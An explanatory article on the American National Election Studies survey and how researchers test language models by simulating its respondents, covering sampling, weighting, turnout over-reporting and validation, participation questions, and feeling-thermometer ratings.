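# Testing language models on the American National Election Studies: political participation and feelings toward candidates

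## The survey and the simulated respondent

The American National Election Studies (ANES) has surveyed American citizens about elections, political participation and public opinion since 1948. Its main survey is the ANES Time Series Study, a long questionnaire that a national sample answers before and after each presidential election. Political scientists use it to study who votes, for whom, and how people feel about the candidates. In recent years researchers have also used it to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They describe a real respondent to a model, ask it how that person would answer a survey question, and compare its answer with the one the person gave ANES.

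### A national survey since 1948

Angus Campbell and Robert Kahn of the University of Michigan directed the first study, which they regarded as a pilot. They interviewed 577 people before the 1948 election and again afterwards, according to ANES's published history. Michigan then surveyed voters at all thirteen presidential and midterm elections from 1952 to 1976, usually with funding only for the interviews. In 1977 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) made the series a national resource and gave it two conflicting goals. ANES was to keep asking the same questions, so that researchers could compare years, and also to improve them. Michigan, Stanford, Duke and the University of Texas at Austin now run the project together. NSF awarded $14 million for the 2024 study (ANES, 2022).

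Since 2004, ANES has run the Time Series Study only in presidential years. It interviews each respondent twice, and in 2024 the first round ran from August 3 to Election Day, November 5, and the second from November 7 to February 17, 2025. Respondents say in the first interview whether they intend to vote and for whom, and in the second what they did. Each interview covers hundreds of questions. *Methodology Report for the ANES 2020 Time Series Study* (DeBell, Amsbary and colleagues, 2022) gives median times of 71 minutes before the election and 78 minutes after it. Each person's background, party, opinions, intentions and reported behavior are linked in a single record.

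Unlike most online polls, ANES uses a probability sample, in which people are chosen at random and each member of the population has a known probability of selection. It therefore does not accept volunteers, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* page. The population is US citizens aged 18 or older who live outside institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. To find new respondents in 2020, ANES randomly drew 16,920 addresses from the Postal Service's list of homes that receive mail. A member of each household that replied filled in a short online form, the software randomly picked one adult citizen living there, and only that person could take the survey. Coverage is slightly incomplete. For example, ANES left out addresses where more than four homes share one mailbox, and DeBell and colleagues expect this to cause some bias because such homes more often house poorer people and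 members of minority groups.

Interviewers visited people at home in every Time Series Study through 2016. The pandemic prevented home visits in 2020, so ANES moved almost everything online. In 2024 it resumed home visits for part of the sample. The 2024 counts below come from ANES's *2024 Time Series Study* page, and the 2024 response rates come from the user guide released with the first data (ANES 2025). The 2020 figures come from DeBell and colleagues and the ANES (2021) user guide.

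| | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews before the election | 8,280 | 5,521 |
| New respondents among them | 5,441 | 3,350 |
| Returning respondents from earlier studies | 2,839 | 2,171 |
| Interviews after the election | 7,449 | 4,964 |
| How people answered before the election | 7,782 online, 359 by video, 139 by telephone | 4,234 online, 966 face to face, 245 on paper, 76 by telephone |
| Response rate among new respondents | 36.7% | 33% (face-to-face sample), 36% (web sample) |

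Roughly two thirds of the newly sampled households gave no interview, even though ANES enclosed cash with the invitation and promised more. People who will spend over an hour answering questions about politics probably differ from those who ignore the invitation.

### What the weights do

ANES corrects for part of this with weights. A weight is a number that sets how much one respondent's answers count. Weights adjust for unequal chances of selection and for nonresponse. If yᵢ is 1 when person i gave a certain answer and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is that person's weight, the weighted share of the sample giving the answer is

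Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

In an invented sample of 100 people, 60 have a college degree and 40 do not, while in the population 40% have a degree and 60% do not. If 90% of the graduates and 60% of the others say they voted, the raw turnout figure is 78%. Giving each graduate a weight of 40/60 and everyone else a weight of 60/40 lowers it to 72%, which matches the population's mix of education. The correction works only to the extent that graduates who answered the survey resemble graduates who did not.

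DeBell and colleagues describe the weights as "required for valid inferences about the population". They report an average design effect of 1.85 for the 2020 pre-election data, meaning that the sample design and weights make the variance of a typical estimate 1.85 times what a simple random sample of the same size would give. The 8,280 interviews therefore give about the same precision as 4,480 from a simple random sample, and a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points either way.

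The sample represents the country as a whole, and ANES advises against using it for individual states. ANES also says the survey is designed for understanding behavior and attitudes, not for forecasting election results.

### Other data under the same name

ANES also publishes data from other samples. It often runs more than one survey in a year, and users confused them, so starting with the 2008 study it stopped labeling its main surveys by year alone. In 2020, for example, ANES ran the Exploratory Testing Survey (ETS) from April 10 to April 18 to try out questions for that autumn's Time Series Study, the main survey. The two can be hard to tell apart because ANES announced the ETS data under the heading "2020 Pilot Study Data Available".

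The ETS has 3,080 respondents, all from three opt-in online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up with a company to take surveys. The chance that a given citizen would be in such a pool is unknown, so the sample lacks the link to the electorate that a probability sample has. ANES supplies no weights for the data and, on the page for its *2020 Exploratory Testing Survey* (2020), cautions users against drawing conclusions from it about the distribution of opinions in the electorate. ANES gives the same warning for its *2024 Exploratory Testing Survey* (2024), which has 1,258 respondents from another opt-in panel.

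A researcher can still test whether a language model reproduces the answers of these 3,080 panel members in one week of April 2020, but success would not show that the model can reproduce the answers of the electorate. Because the survey took place in April, the ETS could record whether people meant to vote that November, but not whether they did.

ANES builds its cumulative data file from the Time Series Studies of 1948 to 2024, recoding questions that it judges comparable into common variables. This makes it easier to study many elections at once, but loses detail. According to the update log for ANES's *Time Series Cumulative Data File*, the file had 1,029 variables in November 2021, and 710 of them had no corresponding question in the 2020 study. The recoding also sometimes introduces errors. ANES found in 2019 that it had built a turnout variable for 2016 from the wrong source, and in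 early 2026 it had to correct the ratings of conservatives on the feeling thermometer, the 0-to-100 scale on which people rate how warmly they feel toward a person or group. Two researchers using different releases can therefore have different human answers to compare with a model's.

### How a respondent becomes a simulated respondent

A language model is a program that computes the probability of each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. After its developers train it on a very large body of writing, it can continue almost any text, including a half-completed questionnaire. Researchers first simulated ANES respondents with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and the basic procedure has changed little since.

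The researcher starts with one row of the ANES data file, which holds the answers of a single person. Some of the recorded traits, such as age, race, education and party, go into a short description called the profile. One answer stays out of it. This is the target, the answer that the model has to predict. The researcher then gives the model a prompt, the text from which it works, containing the profile and the survey question. An invented example, with simplified question wording, might read:

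> You are a 58-year-old white woman living in Ohio. You are married and finished high school. Your household earns about $60,000 a year. You think of yourself as an independent who leans Republican, and you follow politics some of the time. Did you vote in the November 2020 presidential election? Answer "yes" or "no".

Suppose that the woman behind this profile told ANES she had voted. If the model's output is "yes", the researcher counts a hit, and if it is "no", a miss. With some models the researcher can also read off the probabilities directly, say 0.8 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", which keeps information that a single word throws away. Then comes the next row of the file. Several thousand simulated respondents make up a silicon sample, and the researcher can compute its turnout in the same way as for the human one:

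Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where pᵢ is the model's probability that person i answers "yes" and wᵢ is the weight that ANES gave the real person i.

In the formula, the survey supplies the people, in roughly the right proportions, and the model supplies only the answer that goes with each description. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the model has the right probabilities for each kind of person, such as a 58-year-old Ohioan who leans Republican, including people who write little and are seldom written about. If it does, it doesn't matter in itself that the model's training text over-represents some groups, as writing on the internet certainly does.

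The prompt contains nothing about the woman except the profile. If ten respondents share a profile, the model assigns all ten the same probabilities, even though some may have voted and others stayed home for reasons that no one recorded. The profile must also exclude any answer that reveals the target. For example, if the model is predicting whether she voted, a profile that names the candidate she voted for reveals the answer. Researchers call this leakage, and it can make a model look far more accurate than it is.

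### Why researchers choose the ANES

ANES appeals to researchers partly for practical reasons. Anyone can download the data free of charge and without an account. The files contain the individual answers researchers need to build profiles, while many polls publish only percentages. The wording of the core questions also changes slowly, so a test run on the 2012 study is fairly easy to repeat on the 2016 or 2020 study. Nicholas Valentino, one of the project's principal investigators, told Michigan's Center for Political Studies that ANES does not change a measure unless the alternative is known to be better, though about 30% of the content concerns the contemporary moment. Researchers can also check the survey itself against the actual election results. For several of its studies, including 2024, ANES has also released files that check respondents' turnout against voter records.

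ANES (2025) reported that its bibliography of works using the data had passed 10,000 entries. Books, articles and tables about the ANES are widely available online, as are the data files, so a model may have learned from text that reports the results it is supposed to predict. This is also leakage, but through the training data, and it is harder to rule out because developers rarely publish everything they trained on.

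Some of these simulations are meant only to test the model, by comparing its answers with real ANES answers to see how well it represents different kinds of Americans. A more ambitious purpose is to replace respondents, so that a researcher with a new question could put it to a silicon sample instead of interviewing people.

Simulated respondents are attractive because surveying people is expensive and hard to fund. In 2020 ANES paid each respondent between $50 and $410, on top of its other costs. Michigan's Institute for Social Research (2026), in *American National Election Studies finding ways to listen to American political voices*, described voters as less and less willing to talk to researchers, with less funding available than ever to run the studies. The American Political Science Association (APSA, 2026) counts the ANES among the essential data projects that depend on NSF's directorate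 for the social, behavioral and economic sciences. The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027 proposed to dismantle that directorate. COSSA (2026), a consortium of social science associations, reported in *Issue 17 (September 8)* of its newsletter that NSF appeared to be moving that way already, having left the directorate out of a round of basic research funding in August.

A silicon sample of the kind described above still depends on the survey, since its profiles and weights come from people whom ANES interviewed, but it could replace asking further questions. A simulated answer is useful as a replacement only when real respondents have not answered the question, so nobody can check it directly. Any confidence in it has to come from testing the model on other questions that respondents have already answered.

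## How the survey records turnout and other participation

Checking a model's answer about whether someone voted is complicated because ANES data can hold three different measures of turnout for one person in one election. Intended turnout is whether the respondent says before the election that she will vote. Self-reported turnout is whether she says afterwards that she did. Validated turnout comes from official voter records, which researchers search for her name and address. Because they sometimes cannot find her, this measure has a third possible value besides "voted" and "did not vote".

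The measures can disagree about one person. Suppose a man tells ANES in September that he does not intend to vote. In November a friend drives him to the polling place, he votes, and he truthfully reports this in the second interview. But he registered under a surname he no longer uses, so the researchers find no record of him. His neighbor intends to vote but doesn't because she has to work late on Election Day. She then says that she voted, although her record shows that she did not.

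### How ANES asks about voting

Before the 2020 election, ANES first asked respondents to the Time Series Study whether they had already voted. Those who said yes had to confirm it and say how they had voted, and one of the answer options was "not completely sure whether you voted or not." ANES then asked the others a yes-or-no question: "Do you intend to vote in the November election for President?" The data therefore contain no intended turnout for early voters, and a researcher who uses that question alone drops them. A great many Americans voted early in 2020.

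The standard post-election turnout question is worded to make it easy to admit to not voting. Respondents are first told that many people could not vote because they weren't registered, were sick or didn't have time. Three of the four possible answers are for nonvoters: they did not vote, thought about it but didn't, or usually vote but didn't this time. The fourth is that they are sure they voted.

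The ETS, the opt-in survey of April 2020, asked respondents about voting in the 2016 election, three and a half years earlier. ANES randomly assigned them to one of two forms. Form 1 names Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton as the major candidates and asks whether the respondent definitely voted, definitely did not vote, or is not completely sure. Anyone who is not sure must then choose between "probably voted" and "probably did not vote". Form 2 states that a few people claim to have voted when they did not, and that "We can tell they did not vote by checking with official government records". It then asks what those records will show about the respondent.

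The forms differ in more than the warning. Only form 1 names the candidates, which may help people remember, and only form 1 lets them say they are unsure. A difference in reported turnout between the two groups would therefore not measure the effect of the warning alone. Anyone simulating these respondents also needs to know which form each person got, so that the prompt contains the question that person answered.

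The 2020 Time Series Study also asked people whether they had voted in 2016, using two versions of the question, one of which included the warning about official records. In the raw counts from tidy-survey-r's *ANES 2020 Derived Variable Codebook*, which accompanies a textbook on survey analysis, 76% of people who got one version said they had voted, compared with 80% of those who got the other. Wording can evidently change reported turnout by a few points, but both figures are far above the official 2016 turnout of about 59%.

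Even a blank in a profile can cause leakage. ANES asked people whom they had voted for in 2016 only if they said they had voted, so 1,643 respondents in the same codebook were not asked. A profile that shows the 2016 vote choice as blank therefore reveals that the person did not say they had voted.

The ETS asked people how they would vote in November 2020 in a contest between Trump and Joe Biden, and then in one between Trump and Bernie Sanders. Both questions include "probably not vote" as an answer, so the same person can intend to vote in one contest and stay home in the other.

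### Reported turnout and official turnout

In *Validating Self-Reported Turnout by Linking Public Opinion Surveys with Administrative Records*, Enamorado and Imai (2020) report that 76.0% of ANES respondents, after weighting, said they had voted in 2016, while official turnout was 58.8%. The official figure is approximate because nobody can count the eligible population exactly. They also report that the gap had exceeded 15 percentage points in each of the last five presidential elections. The presence of an interviewer made little difference in 2016, with reported turnout at 78.0% face to face and 75.3% online.

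About two thirds of eligible citizens voted in 2020, and a slightly smaller share voted in 2024. For the 2024 study, ANES (2026) matched its sample to official records. Of the 5,276 people it looked for, it found that 3,754 had voted and 850 had not, and it found no satisfactory record for the other 672. Turnout among the 5,276 was therefore 71% if none of those 672 voted, and 82% if they voted at the same rate as the rest. Both figures are higher than national turnout, but they come from raw counts, and about two fifths of the people interviewed before the 2024 election had stayed with the study since 2016, which people with no interest in politics are unlikely to do.

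Almost everyone answers the turnout question. *Racial/Ethnic and Socioeconomic Status Differences in Voting Behavior*, an analysis from Michigan State University, had usable answers from 4,955 of the 4,964 people interviewed after the 2024 election.

Stated intentions to vote also overstate turnout. UnHerd compared them with voter records in the 2020 Cooperative Election Study, an online survey of 60,000 people. Of those who said they were certain to vote, 27% had no validated vote. Some of them may have voted but not been matched to their records, since respondents supply their own addresses, and many addresses were missing or unusable when Enamorado and Imai matched the 2016 survey.

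### Where the gap comes from

Some people who did not vote say they did. Voters may be more likely than nonvoters to agree to an interview about politics, which researchers call selection or nonresponse bias. The pre-election interview may also prompt some people to vote, an effect called mobilization.

Let R be turnout as respondents report it and V their actual turnout. Let V₀ be the turnout they would have had if ANES had never contacted them, and P turnout in the whole population. Then

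R − P = (R − V) + (V − V₀) + (V₀ − P),

or, in words, the gap equals false reporting plus mobilization plus selection.

Jackman and Spahn (2018), in *Why Does the American National Election Study Overestimate Voter Turnout?*, used voter records to estimate the sources of the overestimate in the face-to-face part of the 2012 study, where reported turnout was at least 13 points too high. They attribute 6 points to false reports, 4 to nonresponse and 3 to mobilization, so more than half of the excess came from people who were telling the truth.

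The pre-election interview is long enough that it could plausibly mobilize respondents to vote. This makes simulation harder, because a model may have learned the turnout of married Ohioans in their fifties, but almost none of the people included in that figure had such an interview.

Survey answers and official totals are not enough to separate the causes of high reported turnout. In *A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation*, Niitsoo, Rebane and Jüristo (2026) combined both kinds of data in a model and applied it to Estonia's 2023 election. False reporting and selection both show up mainly as higher reported turnout, so they had to add assumptions from outside the data, such as the likely response rate. Individual records can supply the missing information if researchers find the right record for each respondent.

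### How much is false reporting?

Enamorado and Imai matched the 4,271 respondents of the 2016 study to a commercial file of more than 180 million registered voters. The two sources share no identification number. Their software therefore compared each respondent with every voter of the same sex in the same state on first name, last name, age, house number, street and zip code. For each pair it computed the probability that both records belong to one person:

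ξ = λM / (λM + (1 − λ)U).

λ is the share of all compared pairs that are true matches. M is the probability of the observed pattern of agreement if the two records belong to the same person, and U is its probability if they belong to different people. M and U each multiply one factor per field, so a field counts for a lot when records of the same person usually agree on it and records of different people rarely do. The voter with the highest ξ became the candidate match. If that ξ was below 0.75, they also searched other states.

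Human reviewers then rejected 284 of the matches. In 124 of these, the software had apparently paired a respondent with a relative of the same name in the same household. The review made a considerable difference to the result:

| Measure of 2016 turnout | Share voting |
|---|---|
| ANES respondents' own reports | 76.0% |
| Records matched by software alone | 65.0% |
| Records matched by software, then reviewed | 59.8% |
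| Official turnout | 58.8% |

After the review, the respondents' validated turnout was within sampling error of the official rate. If that is right, the weighted sample voted at about the same rate as the country, so false reports account for about 16 points of the 17-point gap, and selection and mobilization explain almost none of it. Enamorado and Imai attribute more than 90% of the gap to false reports.

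Berent, Krosnick and Lupia (2011), in *The Quality of Government Records and Over-estimation of Registration and Turnout*, had reached a very different conclusion after comparing government records from six states with answers from the 2008 ANES Panel Study, a separate ANES survey. They argued that a validated turnout rate close to the official one can result from two errors that partly cancel, because voters are more likely to take part in surveys and researchers fail to find some of their records. Suppose official turnout is 60%, 80% of respondents say they voted, and researchers find voting records for 65%. All 80% may have voted, with records not found for 15%, though the usual reading is that those 15% lied.

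A search for a respondent's voting record can fail because people move, change their names or give a nickname, or because clerks and respondents make typing errors. One Florida county did not report who had voted in 2004 until ten months after the election. States also keep their files differently, so a matching rule that works in one state can fail in another. When Berent and colleagues found a record, it agreed with the respondent's answer at a very high rate, and they concluded that self-reports might be the more accurate measure. They returned to the question in *Measuring Voter Registration and Turnout in Surveys* (2016).

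Enamorado and Imai reply that a high overall rate of agreement can hide false reports by nonvoters. In their 2016 data, 98.5% of matched voters said they had voted, but so did 30.8% of matched nonvoters. Because matched voters outnumbered matched nonvoters by almost eight to one, about 95% of all matched respondents still gave an answer that agreed with the record.

This is good evidence that nonvoters often claim to have voted, but weaker evidence that such claims explain nine tenths of the gap. In the same figures, only about 90 respondents claimed to have voted when their matched record showed no vote. Several hundred more claimed to have voted but had no matched record, and the estimate depends on counting them as nonvoters. In defense of the match, Enamorado and Imai note that they found records for 69.9% of the respondents to the post-election interview, close to the 70.3% of citizens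 who say in the Current Population Survey, the Census Bureau's large household survey, that they are registered. But the comparison assumes that ANES respondents register at about the same rate as other citizens, which Berent and colleagues doubt. In the ANES, 89.2% said they were registered.

Evidence that does not depend on matching also points to some false reporting. In *Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Reports*, Holbrook and Krosnick used the item count technique, in which respondents are given a list of activities and say only how many they have done. One group's list includes voting and the other's does not, so the difference between the groups' average counts estimates turnout without anyone having to admit to not voting. In a national telephone survey, the technique produced a significantly lower turnout estimate than direct questions did. Selection cannot explain the difference,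 because both methods drew on people who had agreed to take part.

A Pew Research Center survey suggests that selection into the sample also inflates turnout estimates. Turnout verified in voter records implied a national rate of about 44%, above the official count but below the self-reported rate. Failed matches to the records might account for part of the gap between the self-reported and verified rates, but they cannot explain why the verified rate was higher than the official count.

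Estimates of the share of the gap due to false reporting thus run from just under half in 2012 to more than nine tenths in 2016, and they depend heavily on how researchers treat respondents they cannot match to a voter record. To reduce the number of unmatched respondents in 2024, ANES used the post-election interview to show many respondents up to five voter records that might be theirs, with name, birth date and address, and asked them to pick the right one or correct it. ANES still warns that errors may be common and says the most conservative course is to treat people without a record as missing data, but many analysts count them as nonvoters. The 2020 study gives analysts another choice, because ANES matched its respondents to the files of two commercial vendors.

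Among people who did not vote in 2016, those who were educated, partisan or interested in politics were more likely than others to say they had voted, as were African Americans. Educated people and those interested in politics are also more likely to vote. Self-reports can therefore make nonvoters look less like voters than they are, because the nonvoters who most resemble voters tend to be counted as voters.

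### The participation battery

ANES also asks about political acts other than voting. In the ETS, the question was whether respondents had done any of these things during the past 12 months:

- attended a meeting about political or social concerns
- given money to an organization concerned with such an issue
- joined a protest march, rally or demonstration
- posted online about a political issue or campaign
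- tried to persuade anyone to vote one way or another
- worn a campaign button, or put up a sticker or sign
- given money to a candidate, a party or another group that supported or opposed candidates
- gotten into a political argument with someone.

The instruction was to mark all that apply. People who had done none of the activities could mark "None of these", but the software accepted that answer only if they had marked nothing else.

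The 12 months ran from April 2019 to April 2020. They included most of the Democratic primary campaign but ended before the mass protests that followed the killing of George Floyd in May 2020. When simulating these respondents, a model that associates 2020 with protest may answer that they joined marches that had not yet happened.

The Time Series Study instead has a separate yes-or-no question for most of these acts, asked after the election, and several of the oldest items refer to the campaign rather than to the past year. Someone who argued for a candidate in the summer before an election year could truthfully mark the ETS item and say no to its Time Series counterpart. Respondents also have to choose "no" in a yes-or-no question, whereas an unmarked box in a list may mean that they did not do the thing or that they skimmed past it. A prompt that turns the ETS list into eight separate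 questions is therefore slightly different from the question respondents answered.

Most people do few of these things in a year, so accuracy is a poor measure for the rarer acts. If 8% of a sample had joined a protest, a model that answered "no" for everyone (the majority baseline) would be 92% accurate but would identify none of the protesters.

Researchers often add the acts up into a score. With eight items, it runs from 0 to 8:

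C = a₁ + a₂ + … + a₈,

where each a is 1 if the person marked that act and 0 if not. The score is convenient, but it discards most of what the respondent said. The eight boxes allow 256 combinations and the score only nine values. A score of 2 alone covers 28 different pairs of acts. One person with that score may have posted a comment and had an argument, while another gave money to a candidate and went to a meeting. If a model predicts the second pair for the first person, it gets the score exactly right and four of the eight acts wrong.

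The score also gives every act the same weight, however long it took. The two items about money overlap, so a single donation to a group that campaigns on an issue and backs candidates could count twice. The average score can also be right by accident if a model predicts too many protesters and too few people who argue about politics. A test that reports only the score or its average cannot detect such errors, so the researcher has to compare the model's predictions with the survey answers for each act.

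### Predicting the answer or the record

Apart from larger campaign donations, the acts in the battery leave no public record, so a model can only predict what people say they did. For turnout, the researcher has to choose whether the model should predict the survey answer or the official record, and a prediction that matches one will often not match the other.

In 2016, self-reported turnout was 76.0% and validated turnout was 59.8%, so the two measures must disagree for at least 16% of respondents, after weighting. A model that predicted every official record correctly would score at most 84% against the survey answers, and answering "yes" for everyone would score 76%. A model that reproduced every survey answer, including the false claims of voting, would also score at most 84% against the records. If Berent and colleagues are right, some of the answers counted as wrong would be true claims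 that researchers failed to confirm.

These errors would be more common for some groups than for others. Among nonvoters, graduates who are interested in politics are the most likely to say they voted. If a model correctly predicted that they did not vote, a test against the survey answers would count that prediction as wrong more often than it would for nonvoters with little schooling and no interest in politics.

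## How the feeling thermometer works

ANES has collected ratings of candidates since the 1960s with its 0-to-100 feeling thermometer. There are official records of turnout but not of feelings toward a candidate, so a model can only predict the rating that a respondent gave.

### What respondents see

In the ETS, the opt-in survey of April 2020, ANES showed respondents a picture of a thermometer and explained the scale. A rating between 50 and 100 means that the respondent feels favorable and warm toward the person, and a rating between 0 and 50 means that they don't. ANES told respondents to give a 50 if they didn't "feel particularly warm or cold" and to leave the box empty if they didn't recognize the name.

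ANES has traditionally used a picture of a thermometer with nine labeled points. A rating of 0 means a very cold or unfavorable feeling, 50 means no feeling at all, and 100 means a very warm or favorable feeling. The other labels are at 15, 30, 40, 60, 70 and 85, and respondents may also give numbers in between.

The ETS respondents rated 16 people, starting with Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Joe Biden, and then 14 groups, including the two parties. The date matters for some of these people. In April 2020, Kamala Harris was a senator who had dropped out of the Democratic primaries, and Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, was still popular in both parties. A model trained on later writing may give them the more partisan ratings of later years.

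In the 2024 study, the computer version showed Harris, Trump and Biden first, in random order (ANES, 2025). The paper questionnaire always started with Biden (copy available from CSES, 2025, an international project that compares election surveys). In both versions, respondents rated the candidates one after another and could compare them. Asking a model about each candidate in a separate prompt removes that context.

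### Missing ratings

An empty box in the ETS should mean that the respondent doesn't recognize the person, but some people may have skipped the question. The 2024 paper questionnaire has no rule for unfamiliar names. Someone who has heard of Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president that year, but knows nothing about him might give a 50 on one form and no rating on another.

A model will usually produce a number for everyone unless the prompt lets it decline, so the researcher has to decide how to handle survey respondents who gave no rating. Suppose 60 of 100 people rate Gretchen Whitmer, the governor of Michigan, at 55 on average, and 40 say they don't know. If the researcher drops the 40, the average is 55 but describes only the people who rated her. Replacing the missing ratings with 50s lowers the average to 53 and adds 40 neutral ratings that nobody gave. The 2024 data file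 records "don't know" as −8, so leaving those codes in by mistake would lower the average to 29.8.

Dropping the 40 is usually the best of these choices, as long as the researcher also drops the same people from the silicon sample. But people who cannot rate Whitmer probably follow politics less than the others, and their feelings may be harder to predict from their party, so leaving them out can make a model look better than it is. A fuller test would first ask the model whether the person would rate Whitmer at all. The problem is much smaller for Trump and Biden, because almost everyone knows who they are.

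### What the answers look like

Most people choose a labeled number or another round one, and few give a rating like 63. Answers therefore pile up at values such as 0, 50, 70, 85 and 100, a pattern statisticians call heaping. A model whose answers spread smoothly over the scale could get the average right and still produce a distribution very different from that of real respondents.

Ratings of candidates who divide the parties tend to have two peaks, one near the cold end and one near the warm end, so the average describes hardly anyone. If half of a sample gives a candidate 0 and the other half gives 100, the average is 50, the same as in a sample where everyone feels neutral and answers 50. A score that compares whole distributions, such as one based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, can distinguish the two samples. Ratings of lesser-known politicians usually have a larger share at 50, fewer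 at the extremes and more missing answers.

Political scientists often use the thermometer to measure affective polarization, the tendency of party supporters to see the other side as a group to shun. They subtract a person's rating of the other party from that person's rating of their own party, or do the same with the two presidential candidates. In the table below, the shares for Trump come from *Strong feelings* (2023), a post on the blog Just the Social Facts. The other figures come from Tyler and Iyengar (2023), *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization*.

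| ANES ratings | Earlier study | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents who rated Trump at 100 | 6.4% (2016) | 15.4% |
| Partisans who rated the other party at 0 | 8% (2000) | 40% |
| Average gap between own and other party | 24 degrees (1980) | 51 degrees |
| Average gap between own and other party's candidate | 24 degrees (1980) | 59 degrees |

Ratings run from 0 to 100, so the gap of 59 degrees in 2020 means that partisans rated their own candidate at 59 or higher on average, and the other party's candidate at 41 or lower. Ratings of people's own side have changed little since 1980. The gap has grown almost entirely because ratings of the other side have fallen.

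Ratings of 0 used to be rare. Until 2004, George McGovern in 1972 was the only major candidate whom 10% or more of respondents rated at 0. In 2004, 13% gave George W. Bush a 0, and such ratings increased sharply from 2012 on. A record share of respondents gave Trump a 0 in 2016, and an even larger share did in 2020.

Ratings at the warm end can change within months. *Strong feelings, part 2* (2023) compares the 2020 ANES with later Pew surveys that used the same question. About 15% of respondents rated Trump at 100 around the time of the election, but 10% did in March 2021. If a prompt omits the interview date, it is unclear which of these periods the model's answer should describe.

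In the 2024 study, people who spoke to an interviewer gave the opposing party an average rating of 26, down from 31 in 2016, according to *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further*, published by the political science site Good Authority (2025). People who filled in the questionnaire themselves gave ratings roughly 6 to 8 degrees lower. Party ratings are also a rough guide to feelings about the candidates. In 2020, ratings of Biden and the Democratic Party correlated at 0.77, and ratings of Trump and the Republican Party at 0.78.

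### Votes, job approval and favorability

A thermometer rating is easy to confuse with vote choice or job approval, which are separate questions about the same politician. A vote choice question has people pick one candidate or none, however they feel about them. Job approval concerns performance in office, so ANES could ask about Trump's work as president in 2020 and Biden's in 2024, but not about a challenger who held no office. The ETS offered seven answers to the job approval question, including a neutral one. The Time Series Study asks whether people approve or disapprove, and then whether they do so strongly.

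Favorability questions are closer to the thermometer, but they usually offer only four answers, from very favorable to very unfavorable. The two extreme answers are much broader than ratings of 100 and 0, so they cannot be treated as equivalent. In October 2004, 34% of Americans had a very unfavorable view of Bush, while only 13% of ANES respondents that year rated him at 0.

These answers are all closely related, so including one in the profile causes leakage. If a woman's profile includes her extremely strong approval of Trump's work as president, a model needs little other information to give him a high rating.

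The differences matter most for people who like neither candidate. A hypothetical voter in 2024 rates Trump at 25 and Harris at 10, disapproves of Biden's work as president, and has an unfavorable view of both candidates. He still votes for Trump because he thinks Harris would be worse. His answers are consistent, but they are hard to predict from one another. A model given only his vote will probably predict a warm rating for Trump, since most Trump voters gave one, while a model given only his two ratings might predict that he stayed home.

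Lukewarm partisans vote less often. In the 2004 ANES, turnout was 62% among people who felt relatively cool toward their own party's candidates and 86% among the enthusiastic, according to figures from the political scientist James Campbell cited by the blog Old North State Politics (2018). Most people in the cooler group still voted, so a model that predicts abstention from dislike of both candidates would often be wrong. In May 2024, when Biden was still running, more people had an unfavorable view of both major candidates than in any of the previous ten elections, according to a Pew survey charted in MUFG's *Americans View Both Candidates Unfavorably* (2024).

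### What a rating can mean

People with the same feelings may give different numbers. One person seldom rates any politician above 70, while another gives an 85 to everyone she mildly likes. The thermometer's labels don't set a common standard for how warmly someone must feel to give an 85.

A rating of 50 is especially hard to interpret. The respondent may know the candidate well and feel neutral, may admire her policies but dislike her personally, or may recognize her name but have no opinion. A model can correctly predict the 50 in any of these cases without capturing the respondent's reason for it.

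It is also unclear whether the thermometer measures feelings in particular. Morris Fiorina, a political scientist who served on the ANES board in the 1980s, raises this doubt in *What About Affective Polarization?* (Fiorina, 2024). He recalls that researchers then valued the thermometer mainly as a continuous scale that suited standard statistical methods, and did not assume that emotion determined the answers. ANES added separate questions about emotions in the 1990s after researchers complained that the survey had too few. A low rating of Trump might reflect disgust at his remarks or disagreement with his policies.

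Fiorina also suspects that some people use the scale to cheer for their side, since their answers have no consequences for them. He imagines two friends at a baseball game, one in a Giants jersey and one in a Dodgers jersey, who would each rate the other team's fans at zero. He cites studies in which partisans answered factual questions wrongly in ways that favored their party. When researchers paid for correct answers, these errors fell by nearly half. This evidence is indirect because thermometer ratings have no correct answers, so researchers cannot test them the same way.

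Researchers can still score a model despite these doubts, because the target is the number the respondent gave, but the doubts limit what a good score would mean. A model that predicts a 0 for Trump may have learned how Democrats answer surveys without learning how much they dislike him.

### Does the ANES exaggerate hostility?

The survey's design could make Americans look more hostile than they are. ANES may attract too many strong partisans, or unusually hostile ones. Its many political questions may also put people in a partisan mood before they rate anyone, and people may answer differently online than in front of an interviewer. Tyler and Iyengar tested each possibility. Both disclose ties to ANES, and Iyengar is one of its principal investigators.

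Their benchmark was the General Social Survey (GSS), a national survey that asks little about politics and has mostly used face-to-face interviews. ANES does have a larger share of strong partisans than the GSS. To see how much this matters, Tyler and Iyengar recalculated the average gap between people's ratings of the two parties for each year as

G = pₛGₛ + (1 − pₛ)Gₒ,

where Gₛ is the average gap among strong partisans in the ANES, Gₒ is the average among its other partisans, and pₛ is the share of partisans in the GSS who are strong ones. With the GSS shares, the gap grew by 29.3 degrees between 1978 and 2020, compared with 30.9 in the original data. The difference is small because the gap grew in both groups.

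The strong partisans in the ANES might still be more hostile than strong partisans elsewhere. In 2020, the ANES therefore invited 1,734 members of a GSS panel to answer its post-election questionnaire, and 1,164 did. The average gap between the Biden and Trump ratings in the two samples differed by 3.7 degrees among strong partisans (standard error 2.6) and by 2.2 degrees among other partisans (standard error 3.1). Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero. This is fairly reassuring, although the third of invited GSS members who didn't answer may have been the least interested in politics.

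To test the effect of the political questions, Tyler and Iyengar ran an experiment in May 2022 with 1,000 people from YouGov's online panel. Half answered about 40 political questions, and the other half answered questions about phones, food and shopping. Everyone then rated the two parties. The gap between the ratings was 2.7 degrees smaller in the first group, with a standard error of 3.0, so there was no sign that the political questions made people more hostile. But the questionnaires took only 10 to 12 minutes, while an ANES interview lasts more than an hour. Even the second group had to state their party about seven minutes before the ratings.

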